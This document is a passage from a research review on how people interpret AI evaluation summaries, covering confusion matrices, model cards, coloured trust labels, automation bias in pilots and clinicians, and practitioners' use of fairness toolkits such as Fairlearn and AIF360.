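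### Reading a table of errors

Many fairness metrics are calculated from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts a model's predictions by whether they were right. Suppose a court tests whether a tool can predict which of 1,000 past defendants committed another crime after release.

| | Re-offended | Did not re-offend |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 280 (true positives) | 150 (false positives) |
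| Labelled low risk | 120 (false negatives) | 450 (true negatives) |

"Positive" here means that the tool predicted a new crime. The tool was right about 730 people, or 73%. But a judge may want to know how often it wrongly labels people high risk, and there are two ways to calculate that from the table. Of the 600 people who did not re-offend, the tool labelled 150 (25%) high risk. Of the 430 people it labelled high risk, the same 150 (35%) did not re-offend. The first figure is the false positive rate, which two of Saha's hiring rules compare between women and men. A reader who confuses the two figures cannot tell what a fairness score compares.

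Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, first studied what confuses people about these tables. They interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 online. All the interviewees and 98% of the survey participants had trouble with the terms. One participant asked whether "positive" meant "high risk" or "re-offended". Of the survey participants, 54% did not know in which direction to read the table, and 45% were confused by its layers, for example counting all the positives when asked about true positives.

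The team then ran an experiment with 483 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. None had come across a confusion matrix. Each worker saw one of five displays of real results for two groups of defendants from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict re-offending. The workers answered 11 questions and earned a bonus for correct answers. One display was a standard confusion matrix. Another kept its layout but replaced "positive" and "negative" with plain labels such as "labelled high risk". The other three showed the figures with plain labels in a tree diagram, a bar chart and a flow chart.

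| Display | Correct answers out of 11 | "Easy to understand", from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard table | 6.65 | 2.91 |
| Table with plain labels | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.20 | 5.05 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.91 | 4.76 |

Plain labels made a large difference to both measures, and they take a designer almost no effort to add. They mainly helped people find a number in the table and predict how the tool would treat a new defendant. On questions that asked for a comparison or a percentage, like the 25% and 35% above, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

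The flow chart helped with those questions and added 0.73 correct answers overall, but people did not find it any easier. Among the four displays with plain labels, the order by correct answers is the exact reverse of the order by ease. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and even the flow chart's gain would not pass the stricter threshold that statisticians often use when testing three designs at once. Still, a designer who asked only which display felt easiest would have had no reason to choose the flow chart.

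*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), a later thesis, confuses preference with accuracy when it describes the flow chart as the "most preferred" display in Shen's experiment. The flow chart's advantage was that people gave more correct answers with it. The thesis goes on to use the flow chart and the bar chart together, which may well be a sensible choice despite this error.

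Both teams collected their data in 2019 and early 2020 and studied tools that sort people into two groups. Chatbots produce open-ended text, and their dashboards show different figures. The confusion over terms probably applies to those dashboards too. "Attack success rate" has the same flaw as "positive", because a successful attack is bad for the deployer.

### Replacing a report with a card

Shen's displays all contained the same numbers, but a model card or a summary of an impact assessment leaves some information out. A reader may therefore find it easier because it contains less.

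*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Bracamonte and colleagues gave non-experts short and long versions of a model card. People found the long version harder to understand and interpret, but the short one slightly lowered their trust in the AI. This is some evidence against the worry that a shorter document always increases trust. The experiment measured only how clear the cards seemed and how trustworthy the AI seemed.

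Bogucka and colleagues designed a card that sets out an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards, data and accuracy, with a coloured bar for its risk level under the EU's AI Act. To compare it with a longer impact assessment report that covered the same matters, they gave people a task that involved using the documents. The 235 participants, all in the United States, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public.

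Each participant used the card for one imaginary system and the report for another. One system let supermarket customers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in a supermarket car park. The developers and compliance experts emailed an ethics committee to recommend the system or advise against it. Members of the public emailed the organisation that had installed the system, either to say thank you or to ask for its removal. Two of the researchers marked the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each writer had used.

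| | Email quality, report | Email quality, card | Time, report | Time, card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The card helped all three groups write better emails in less time, with more arguments on average. This result is stronger evidence than a clarity rating, because participants had to find information and use it.

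However, the marks do not measure whether the recommendation was right. An email earned a 5 if it was specific to the system, made a clear recommendation and gave varied reasons, on matters such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The researchers set no correct answer, so one person could recommend the face recognition checkout, another could reject it, and both could get full marks. A card that lists risks beside safeguards also makes it easy to write an email that earns high marks.

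The experiment would have come closer to testing judgment if one system had contained a serious fault that appeared in the report but not on the card. Readers of the card might then have written fluent, well-organised paragraphs recommending a bad system. Some participants seem to have sensed this risk. One developer found the card "a little simple" and suspected something was missing. Among developers and compliance experts, 42% preferred the report, and one compliance expert said its detail allowed a thorough analysis.

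### Trusting a coloured label

Many people would like something shorter than a card. In the focus groups that Bogucka and colleagues held while designing their card, one developer asked for a star rating to help people see how "safe" a system was before they bought it. A member of the public wanted the card to show straight away how safe the product was and who had certified it. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* describes interviews that also found uses for labels, among managers and customers as well as experts and developers. Focus groups and interviews can show that people want labels, but not that labels help them choose better.

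Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, measured how labels affect trust. Pfeuffer showed 100 adults in Germany and Austria pictures of 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label and some without. Pfeuffer explained that red, yellow and green stood for how well a product met seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI. As the label went from red to green, people trusted the products more and were more willing to use them and pay extra for them.

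Pfeuffer set no thresholds for the three coloured levels and assigned the labels to products at random to isolate the label's effect. The participants' trust was understandable, because they had a plausible explanation of the label and almost no other information. But the experiment shows that a label can raise trust even when no testing supports it.

The effect may also have been stronger than it would be in a shop or an office. Each participant saw all three colours in quick succession, which made the differences hard to ignore and may have helped participants guess what the researcher expected.

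Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher reacted more strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red ones less. Pfeuffer treats this as an exploratory finding. The stronger reaction makes sense if these people take the criteria more seriously, but it also means that general AI training might make officials respond more to a badge, whether or not that response is warranted.

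People rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one. Pfeuffer had found the same pattern in an earlier study of labels for data security and privacy. If labels are voluntary, a vendor that expects a red one can stay out of the scheme, and buyers will treat its product as average. Pfeuffer points out that a simple pass badge has a similar weakness, because a product without one may have failed or may never have been assessed. The three providers whose models had no grade on MLCommons' French results page could also benefit if readers treat a missing grade as average.

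### Learning about a system's limits

A designer who worries that a summary inspires too much trust might add a warning about the system's weaknesses. After registering their hypotheses, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 adults in the United Kingdom in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. XAI is explainable AI, which shows users something about how it reached a result.

Participants looked at 15 pictures of skin marks, each with the output of an AI model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. The display gave a melanoma score, a score for the prediction's likely reliability and a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the prediction. Beforehand, each participant got one of five introductions. One had no example predictions. Three gave examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. The last also demonstrated the model's limits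 by showing that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction even though the skin was the same.

For each picture, participants rated from 0 to 100 their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy. They also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the system. Ventura and colleagues calculated how far the participants' answers were from six measures of how well the model performed.

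The warning had a limited and inconsistent effect. The team compared people who saw the model's limits with people who saw no examples, adjusting for differences such as how readily they trusted AI. The calibration of the two groups' trust ratings for individual pictures differed on three of the six measures, and the calibration of their accuracy estimates differed on four. The groups did not differ on the general questionnaire. Whether the examples showed the model at its best or worst made no detectable difference.

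Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. The study used five sets of 15 pictures, and the model did better on some than on others. On average, the set explained about 31% of the variation in how far the trust ratings were from the model's performance, while the introduction added about 3%.

Some of that contrast comes from the arithmetic. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70 for every picture, people whose set had an accuracy of 60% would be off by 10 points, and people whose set had an accuracy of 90% would be off by 20. The set would then explain all the variation in these errors, even though nobody had noticed how well the model was doing. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%, so both had small effects of about the same size.

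The team found no sign that people became better calibrated over the 15 pictures, though its statistical models of calibration over time did not give reliable results. Learning would have been difficult anyway, because participants did not see the correct diagnoses. An official who reads a dashboard before buying a system is in much the same position, because the dashboard does not show how earlier purchases turned out.

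The experiment also casts doubt on trust ratings as a measure. The three ratings of each picture were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so someone who reports trust in a prediction may only be giving a general impression of it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) addresses the earlier question of whether people assess a system's trustworthiness accurately, partly because researchers define and measure trust calibration in so many ways. Ventura's participants made no decision about treatment or about whether to use the model, so the study measured trust and estimates of accuracy, not how well people decided.

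### Choosing a system by its label

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) measured the decisions of 330 people recruited online. They judged skin marks, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake, with ten decisions of each kind. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They found out straight away whether each answer was right, and earned money for each correct one.

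Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The team varied the number of bad systems among the ten and how much participants could see. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. A low score therefore always meant a bad system, but a high score could be misleading, much as a model can do well on a benchmark and badly in use.

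The table shows how often participants who handed over a decision gave it to a bad system. The last column shows the calculated rate if they had picked at random among the high-scoring systems.

| Bad systems out of ten | Names only | With accuracy score | Random pick among high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

People who had only names to go on did about as well as chance. The score helped a lot when most systems were good but very little when most were bad. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people used the score less well as bad systems became more common. Based on the last column, most of the decline may have a simpler explanation. With nine bad systems, four of the ten had a high score and three of those four were bad, so even someone who used the scores perfectly would usually have chosen a bad system.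 The same score can be useful in one market and nearly worthless in another, and readers may not know which kind of market they are in.

The score helped people choose a better system but had no detectable effect on how often they used one. Erlei and colleagues assumed, from earlier research, that people would get about 55% of these decisions right on their own. With six bad systems in the market, a randomly chosen system would be right 45% of the time and a high-scoring one 65% of the time, so seeing scores should have moved participants from answering alone to using a system. With nine bad systems, even a high-scoring system would be right only 34% of the time, so participants should always have answered alone. They still handed over about a third of their decisions.

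The gains therefore came entirely from picking better systems. With three bad systems, the score added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions, and with six it added about 0.8. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Another group of 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw a data-quality score that let them identify the good one with certainty. When they used a system, they nearly always chose the good one, but they made 42% of the decisions themselves, even though that system was right 90% of the time. They used a good system too little, which is the opposite of the error that critics of safety badges usually fear.

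A summary may therefore help a deployer pick the best chatbot on a list but not help it decide whether to launch any of them. Erlei's participants also had advantages that few deployers have. A low score was always a reliable warning, and they learned the result of each choice immediately, whereas a city may need months of complaints to find out that it chose badly.

### From paid participants to purchasing officers

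Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who take surveys or do small tasks online for money. They are fairly good stand-ins for officials for testing whether a figure is comprehensible. If people who earn a bonus for correct answers can't work out what "false positive" means, an official who has never seen the term will probably struggle too. Students can also help find such problems. Shen's seven interviewees came from non-technical university courses, and they stumbled over the same terms as the people in the online survey.

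Bogucka's experiment offers a partial check, because it included people whose jobs are closer to a deployer's. The card improved the compliance experts' emails by 1.28 points, the developers' by 1.36 and the public's by 1.01. An experiment on the public alone would have shown the right direction and roughly the right size of the card's effect, but it would have underestimated the quality of the professionals' emails, which were better than the public's with either document. But the compliance experts may not have been very specialised. The researchers found them through a survey website's filters for legal work and frequent use of AI, and the experts rated their own knowledge of the task at 3.5 out of 5, against 3.1 for the public.

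In Saha's survey, participants with more education tended to score higher. Procurement officers and product managers are probably better educated than the average participant, so they may understand more than the 53% average implies. There is less reason to think that they would be better at recognising when they have misunderstood.

The stand-ins are much weaker evidence about trust and decisions. A participant spends perhaps half an hour with a display, has no colleagues waiting for the product, and faces none of the pressure from costs and sales demonstrations that Johnson and colleagues found in cities. Unlike a participant, an officer can also ask the vendor what a grade covers or refuse to sign until someone has tested the system locally.

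An officer who will have to answer for a failure may read a summary more sceptically than a participant who loses a few pence for a wrong answer. Or the officer may value a green grade because it will justify the purchase if something goes wrong. The experiments can't show which is more common, because nobody in them approved a real system.

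## Automation bias when the summary acts as an adviser

An official can understand a green grade correctly and still rely on it too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself. They have studied it since the 1990s, mostly in cockpits and hospitals, and the EU's AI Act mentions it. Experiments on people who approve AI systems are scarce, so the case for automation bias among deployers depends largely on how closely their decisions resemble those of pilots and nurses.

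### How a cue replaces a search

Suppose a city office is deciding whether to launch a chatbot for shopkeepers. The office sees the green grade early, perhaps in the vendor's first email, before anyone has tried a local question. Accepting the grade takes no work, while checking it means writing test questions, finding someone who knows the rules and reading the answers, so the office stops checking early or never starts. If the chatbot then gives shopkeepers wrong answers, few will realize it and even fewer will tell the office, so the office will have little reason to check more carefully next time.

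The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. People with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the system flagged nothing. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's cue despite contrary evidence or without checking other evidence.

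On a safety dashboard, a missing hazard category can cause an error of omission. AILuminate has no category for wrong answers about local law, so it will never flag them, and an office that relies on it to flag problems won't test for them. An error of commission is more blatant. Suppose the office tests the chatbot on 40 questions about tips, rents and cash payments, and gets six wrong answers. Even with so small a sample, the true error rate on such questions is probably between 7% and 29%. The office commits the error if it launches anyway because the grade is green, since the grade measured something else and was no reason to discount the pilot.

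Complacency is a related failure in which an operator checks an automated system less often than necessary, usually because it has worked well so far and other tasks demand attention. An office that launches a chatbot because of its grade shows automation bias, while one that stops reading the error log after three quiet months is complacent. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

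Neither term should suggest laziness. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that even the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of these errors, and that training does not address all of them. Someone who has worked with an accurate alarm for years has good reason to assume nothing is wrong when it is silent, but that assumption is unsafe for problems the alarm cannot detect.

### Students, pilots and an unreliable aid

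Much of the early evidence comes from the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes five experiments. In the first, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed a marker on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but that the map and gauges were always right.

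The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the screen, and only one student followed none of them.

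On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. A disclaimer that a grade is fallible may therefore have little effect, since these students already believed the aid was fallible and followed it anyway. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Still, students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7 for the others, because it helped them so much with the ordinary events. Anyone who looked only at the average would have recommended the aid, and for many purposes they would have been right, but they might have been wrong if the six missed events had been engine fires.

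Skitka's second experiment tested possible remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner made no difference. Neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's messages, or showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 after the usual training. The training did not reduce errors of omission, perhaps because it is easier to question a message than to notice that one is missing.

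The other three experiments are the most relevant to deployers because they involved no flying. About 200 students read scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about an aeroplane engine, a car or a nuclear reactor. The students learned how reliable each source was, for example 80% for the computer and 90% for the gauges, and chose which to follow. On average, they showed no preference for the computer. In the aeroplane scenario, most followed whichever source was more reliable.

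Skitka concluded that people who follow a wrong instruction have usually failed to look at the other evidence, rather than looked at it and dismissed it. That is plausible, but the scenarios changed several things at once. The students had no joystick to handle and no other events to watch for, and they knew exactly how far to trust each source. The experiments can't show which of these changes removed the bias.

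Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Careful pilots may feel more accountable, so this does not show that feeling accountable causes better checking. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An official who recalls seeing supporting evidence for a purchase could likewise be sincerely mistaken.

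Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Skitka's results are consistent with this, since even the best-trained students followed more than two of the six wrong instructions. The review also found complacency mainly when people had to divide their attention among several tasks, and practice alone did not remove it.

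### Nurses with good and bad predictions

A much larger experiment appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten patients in a remote-monitoring simulation and rated how concerned they were about each one, on a scale up to 10. A good assessor would give high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

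Every display showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. There were four versions:

- the patient's data with no AI help;
- the data with an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- the data with AI annotations that marked the relevant readings;
- the data with both the prediction and the annotations.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

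A fall can exceed 100% because the percentages compare changes in the ratings with how well participants told emergencies from other cases on their own. If participants without AI rated emergencies three points higher than other patients, the best predictions would move their concern by about 1.6 to 2 points in the right direction. The most misleading ones would move it by about 2.9 to 3.6 points in the wrong direction, enough to erase or reverse the distinction.

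The annotations made little difference when they appeared with a prediction, even when the data they marked did not support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". On their own, the annotations had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker.

This result complicates Skitka's conclusion. The contrary evidence was on the same screen as the prediction, and Morey, Rayo and Woods do not think participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI. Their further analyses suggest that participants often could not tell whether a prediction was right. Perhaps evidence has to be as easy to interpret as the automated cue, not just as easy to see. Noticing a slow change in a patient's heart rate takes more skill than reading a percentage in a red bar.

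A tool with these effects could still improve judgment on average. If we use the midpoints, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, and assume for simplicity that every prediction is either very good or very misleading, the average would improve as long as fewer than about 36% of the predictions were misleading. If 10% were misleading, the average gain would be about 43%, but participants would do worse than guessing for one patient in ten, and a hospital that saw only the average would not know this.

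### How far wrong advice misleads professionals

Fully trained professionals resist bad advice better than the Ohio State participants, most of whom were undergraduates, but not by enough to remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the review's clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

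*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* made a similar comparison among clinicians who diagnosed autism with a decision aid.

| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% | 40.0% |

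The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the advice was correct, so a manager who saw only those cases could not have told which of them could work without advice. When the advice was wrong, the more experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group misread more than half of the mammograms.

The autism study also measured confidence. Clinicians were somewhat more confident with the aid (1.33) than without it (1.09), but their confidence did not depend on whether the aid was right. This pattern would fit false confidence, but the evidence for the rise is weak. The researchers call it significant, although its p-value of .058 narrowly misses the usual cut-off of .05.

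NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the errors had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. Trained physicians therefore seem to be vulnerable when they can choose whether to use the AI, which was the question posed in the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

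Patel, who covers the trial in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that the control group scored 84.9% and the group given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. Patel attributes the difference to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial shows the harm from flawed advice, not from AI as such. Patel also takes the result as proof that training doesn't solve the problem. But every physician had taken the training course, so the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without it.

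These losses are larger than some older estimates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgment by 26%. If doctors made mistakes in 20% of cases on their own, that would mean about 25% with wrong advice. Part of the discrepancy arises because the table compares wrong advice with right advice, which combines the harm of one with the help of the other. The fairest measure of an error of commission counts the cases in which someone abandons an initially correct answer for the system's wrong one.

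Some research finds that incorrect advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct recommendations helped a great deal, but incorrect ones pushed accuracy significantly below its starting level. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* observes that junior doctors can gain the most from correct AI advice and lose the most from incorrect advice. Warnings may not prevent this harm. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

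### From single cases to the approval of a system

In these experiments, people judged one case after another, often quickly. Skitka's students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge. A deployer may spend months on one decision, involve lawyers and security staff, and make only a few such decisions a year. The deployer also judges the AI system itself, whereas the nurses judged patients with help from a system.

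Momentary inattention therefore probably matters much less. An official with three months to decide won't miss a pilot report because they were attending to a joystick at the wrong moment. But more time may not solve the rest of the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the research on time pressure as ambiguous, with effects that may depend on the task.

Skitka's scenario experiments, which most resemble a decision made at a desk, found no automation bias. They give the best reason to hope that an office with both a grade and a pilot report will weigh them sensibly. But the students knew that the computer was right 80% of the time and the gauges 90%, whereas no vendor tells a city how often a green grade correctly predicts that a chatbot will get the city's rules right.

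Relying on a cue instead of searching for information seems the part of the mechanism most likely to carry over to deployers, and the tendency could be stronger in them. Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge to check the advice they were given. Someone buying an AI system often has no comparable check until the system goes through local validation, which means testing it on the deployer's own data, users and setting. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and a safety grade based on 12,000 hidden prompts is very hard to check.

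A grade is weaker than the advice in these experiments in that it does not tell anyone what to do. Skitka's aid told students which button to press, but an official who sees a grade of Good still has to decide whether to launch. Green and red lights make that decision easier to skip, and an office that approves every system above a certain grade has removed it.

It is also unclear whether a committee would do better than one person. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone, but they had no particular expertise, and the "co-pilot" had 75 multiplication problems to work on. A security officer whose job is to find faults might be a much better safeguard. But committee members also have other work, and each may assume someone else has checked what the grade covers. If several of them rely on the same dashboard, their agreement adds little evidence, because they would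 all share its mistakes.

Slow feedback could make automation bias worse among deployers than among participants in laboratory studies. Suppose a fifth of green-graded systems are unfit for an office's purpose, and half of the unfit ones fail visibly within a few years. An official who has approved four such systems has a 66% chance of having seen no failures. Among officials with that clean record, about 38% will have approved at least one unfit system. Their record is some evidence for the grade, but much weaker evidence than it probably feels. A laboratory participant who judged 50 cases, with a fifth of them unfit, and learned each result immediately would see about ten failures.

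Immediate feedback does not fully prevent overreliance on AI. Erlei's participants learned the result of each choice right away, yet they still relied on AI systems too often when nearly all of the systems were bad. They could at least change their minds before the next decision. When a city approves an unfit chatbot, that one decision affects every resident who asks it a question until someone notices the problem.

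Morey, Rayo and Woods report that every technology they had tested performed impressively in isolation, which created considerable pressure to deploy it. Organisations then used findings from joint tests of the technology and its users to decide whether to accept it, reject it or invest further. This is limited evidence about organisations, because it comes from the people who developed the tests and includes no figures, but it suggests that good results in isolation can push an organisation towards deployment and that better evidence can still influence its decision.

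### When people trust the system too little

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject an automated system, often after seeing it make a mistake, even if it performs better than the alternative. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that ten described over-reliance or related biases. It also found that some clinicians distrusted AI, dismissed its alerts or were reluctant to adopt it. In some studies, their trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was performing within its expected limits. Erlei's participants likewise underused a highly accurate system, even though they could identify it with certainty.

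An averse deployer can also do harm. Suppose the office rejects the chatbot that got six of 40 questions wrong (15%), while its telephone staff get 20% of the same questions wrong. Residents would be worse off on average, at least if the two made equally serious mistakes. The office could measure its staff's error rate by asking them the same 40 questions. Once it rejects the chatbot, it won't see how the system would have performed, so experience won't correct this mistake either.

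Aversion does not reliably cancel out automation bias, because an official might distrust chatbots in general and still trust the dashboard to identify the safe ones. A chatbot's mistakes are easy to see in a pilot or a newspaper, but a misleading grade looks the same as an accurate one. The order of the evidence may also matter. An office that sees the green grade first might dismiss six wrong answers as early problems. If it has just read about New York's chatbot, it might instead reject a better one without trying it.

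## What practitioners do with fairness toolkits

Several research teams have studied how data scientists and software developers use fairness toolkits, which are free software packages for measuring and reducing a model's unfairness to groups of people. These specialists should be harder to mislead than purchasing officers, because they calculate many of the figures themselves. Most of them build models and so are not typical deployers, but the metrics they choose can end up in the summary that a deployer reads.

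### What a toolkit takes in and shows

Two of the best-known toolkits are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360). For each person in a set of test data, the user supplies the model's prediction, what actually happened and a sensitive attribute such as sex. The toolkit sorts people into groups by that attribute, calculates figures such as the error rate for each group, and reports the gap or ratio between groups in a table or chart. Fairlearn also used to offer a dashboard, which its team no longer develops.

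Both packages include mitigation algorithms designed to shrink the gap. Some change the training data, some change the training process, and others adjust the model's outputs afterwards, for example by using a different threshold for each group.

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, report that AIF360 contains over 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms. IBM recommends the toolkit only for allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes. That includes a model that decides which pupils get extra tutoring, but not a chatbot that answers questions about local law. Someone using the toolkit on the tutoring model would still have to choose among the metrics.

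### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a school district wants to use a model to identify pupils who are likely to fall behind, so it can offer them tutoring. It tests the model on 200 former pupils, half of whom have a parent with a degree.

| | No parent with a degree | A parent with a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 100 | 100 |
| Fell behind | 40 | 20 |
| Selected, of those who fell behind | 32 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
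| Selected, of those who did not | 6 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Selected in total | 38 (38%) | 24 (24%) |

The model passes equalised odds because its false positive and false negative rates are the same in both groups. It fails demographic parity because it selects 38% of the first group and 24% of the second. The second rate is 63% of the first, well below the 80% that US employment guidelines use as a rule of thumb. A dashboard that showed only one of these metrics would be green or red depending on which one it showed.

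The district could satisfy demographic parity by giving each group 31 of the 62 places. The model might then select 28 pupils who fell behind and three who didn't from the first group, and 17 who fell behind and 14 who didn't from the second. This selection would fail equalised odds, because 30% of the pupils who fell behind in the first group would miss out, compared with 15% in the second. Tutoring would also reach 45 pupils who fell behind instead of 48.

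A better model would not remove the conflict. Let *b* be the share of a group that fell behind, *t* the share of those pupils whom the model selects, and *f* the share of the other pupils whom it selects. The model selects a share *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f* of the group. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, as equalised odds requires, the gap between the shares selected is

$$s_1 - s_2 = (b_1 - b_2)(t - f)$$

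Here that is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the two groups have equal shares of struggling pupils, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the model is no more likely to select a struggling pupil than any other.

The choice between the metrics depends on facts about the schools. Equalised odds relies on an accurate record of who fell behind. If teachers mark graduates' children generously, the record will miss some struggling pupils in that group, and the metric won't show that they are missing. Demographic parity avoids that problem because it doesn't use the record, but it also doesn't account for any real difference in need.

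### How practitioners chose

Deng and colleagues gave practitioners a very similar task, with data on about 650 pupils in Portuguese secondary schools. They recruited people who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit, and 11 completed the study. Each participant first built a model to identify pupils for extra tutoring. In an hour-long interview, they explored Fairlearn and AIF360 for about half an hour, chose one, and wrote code to measure and reduce the model's unfairness while thinking aloud.

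Most of the practitioners copied code from the toolkits' tutorials and documentation. Only one tried to reason about the implications of their choice of metric or sensitive attribute. For the model in the table above, a practitioner who copied a tutorial's code could report "fair" or "unfair" depending on which metric the tutorial used.

Seven participants tried to make their model fair by removing or ignoring attributes such as sex or address. None of them considered that other data can stand in for the missing attributes, which is why this approach often fails. For example, parents' jobs reveal a lot about their education.

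The toolkits also affected what the models predicted. Seven participants started with a model that predicted a number, such as a grade, and five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. The switch may be harmless when the final decision is whether to offer a place. But it means choosing a threshold early, after which a pupil who narrowly misses it looks the same as one who is doing very well. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to suit the tool.

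Six participants found Fairlearn's dashboard useful. Two said it let them scan for problems quickly. One had felt uncomfortable because they couldn't see what the toolkit was doing to the data, and felt more at ease as soon as they saw the dashboard. Deng and colleagues did not measure whether the dashboard improved anyone's judgment, so this relief may have been justified or may have been false confidence.

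Participants wanted clearer explanations of the metrics and help from people who knew about education or law. They also wanted visual material for managers and other colleagues without technical training. In an accompanying survey, one respondent asked for scorecards to share with customers and investors. Such a scorecard could help a buyer ask better questions, but its readers might also assume that an expert had chosen a metric that was copied from a tutorial.

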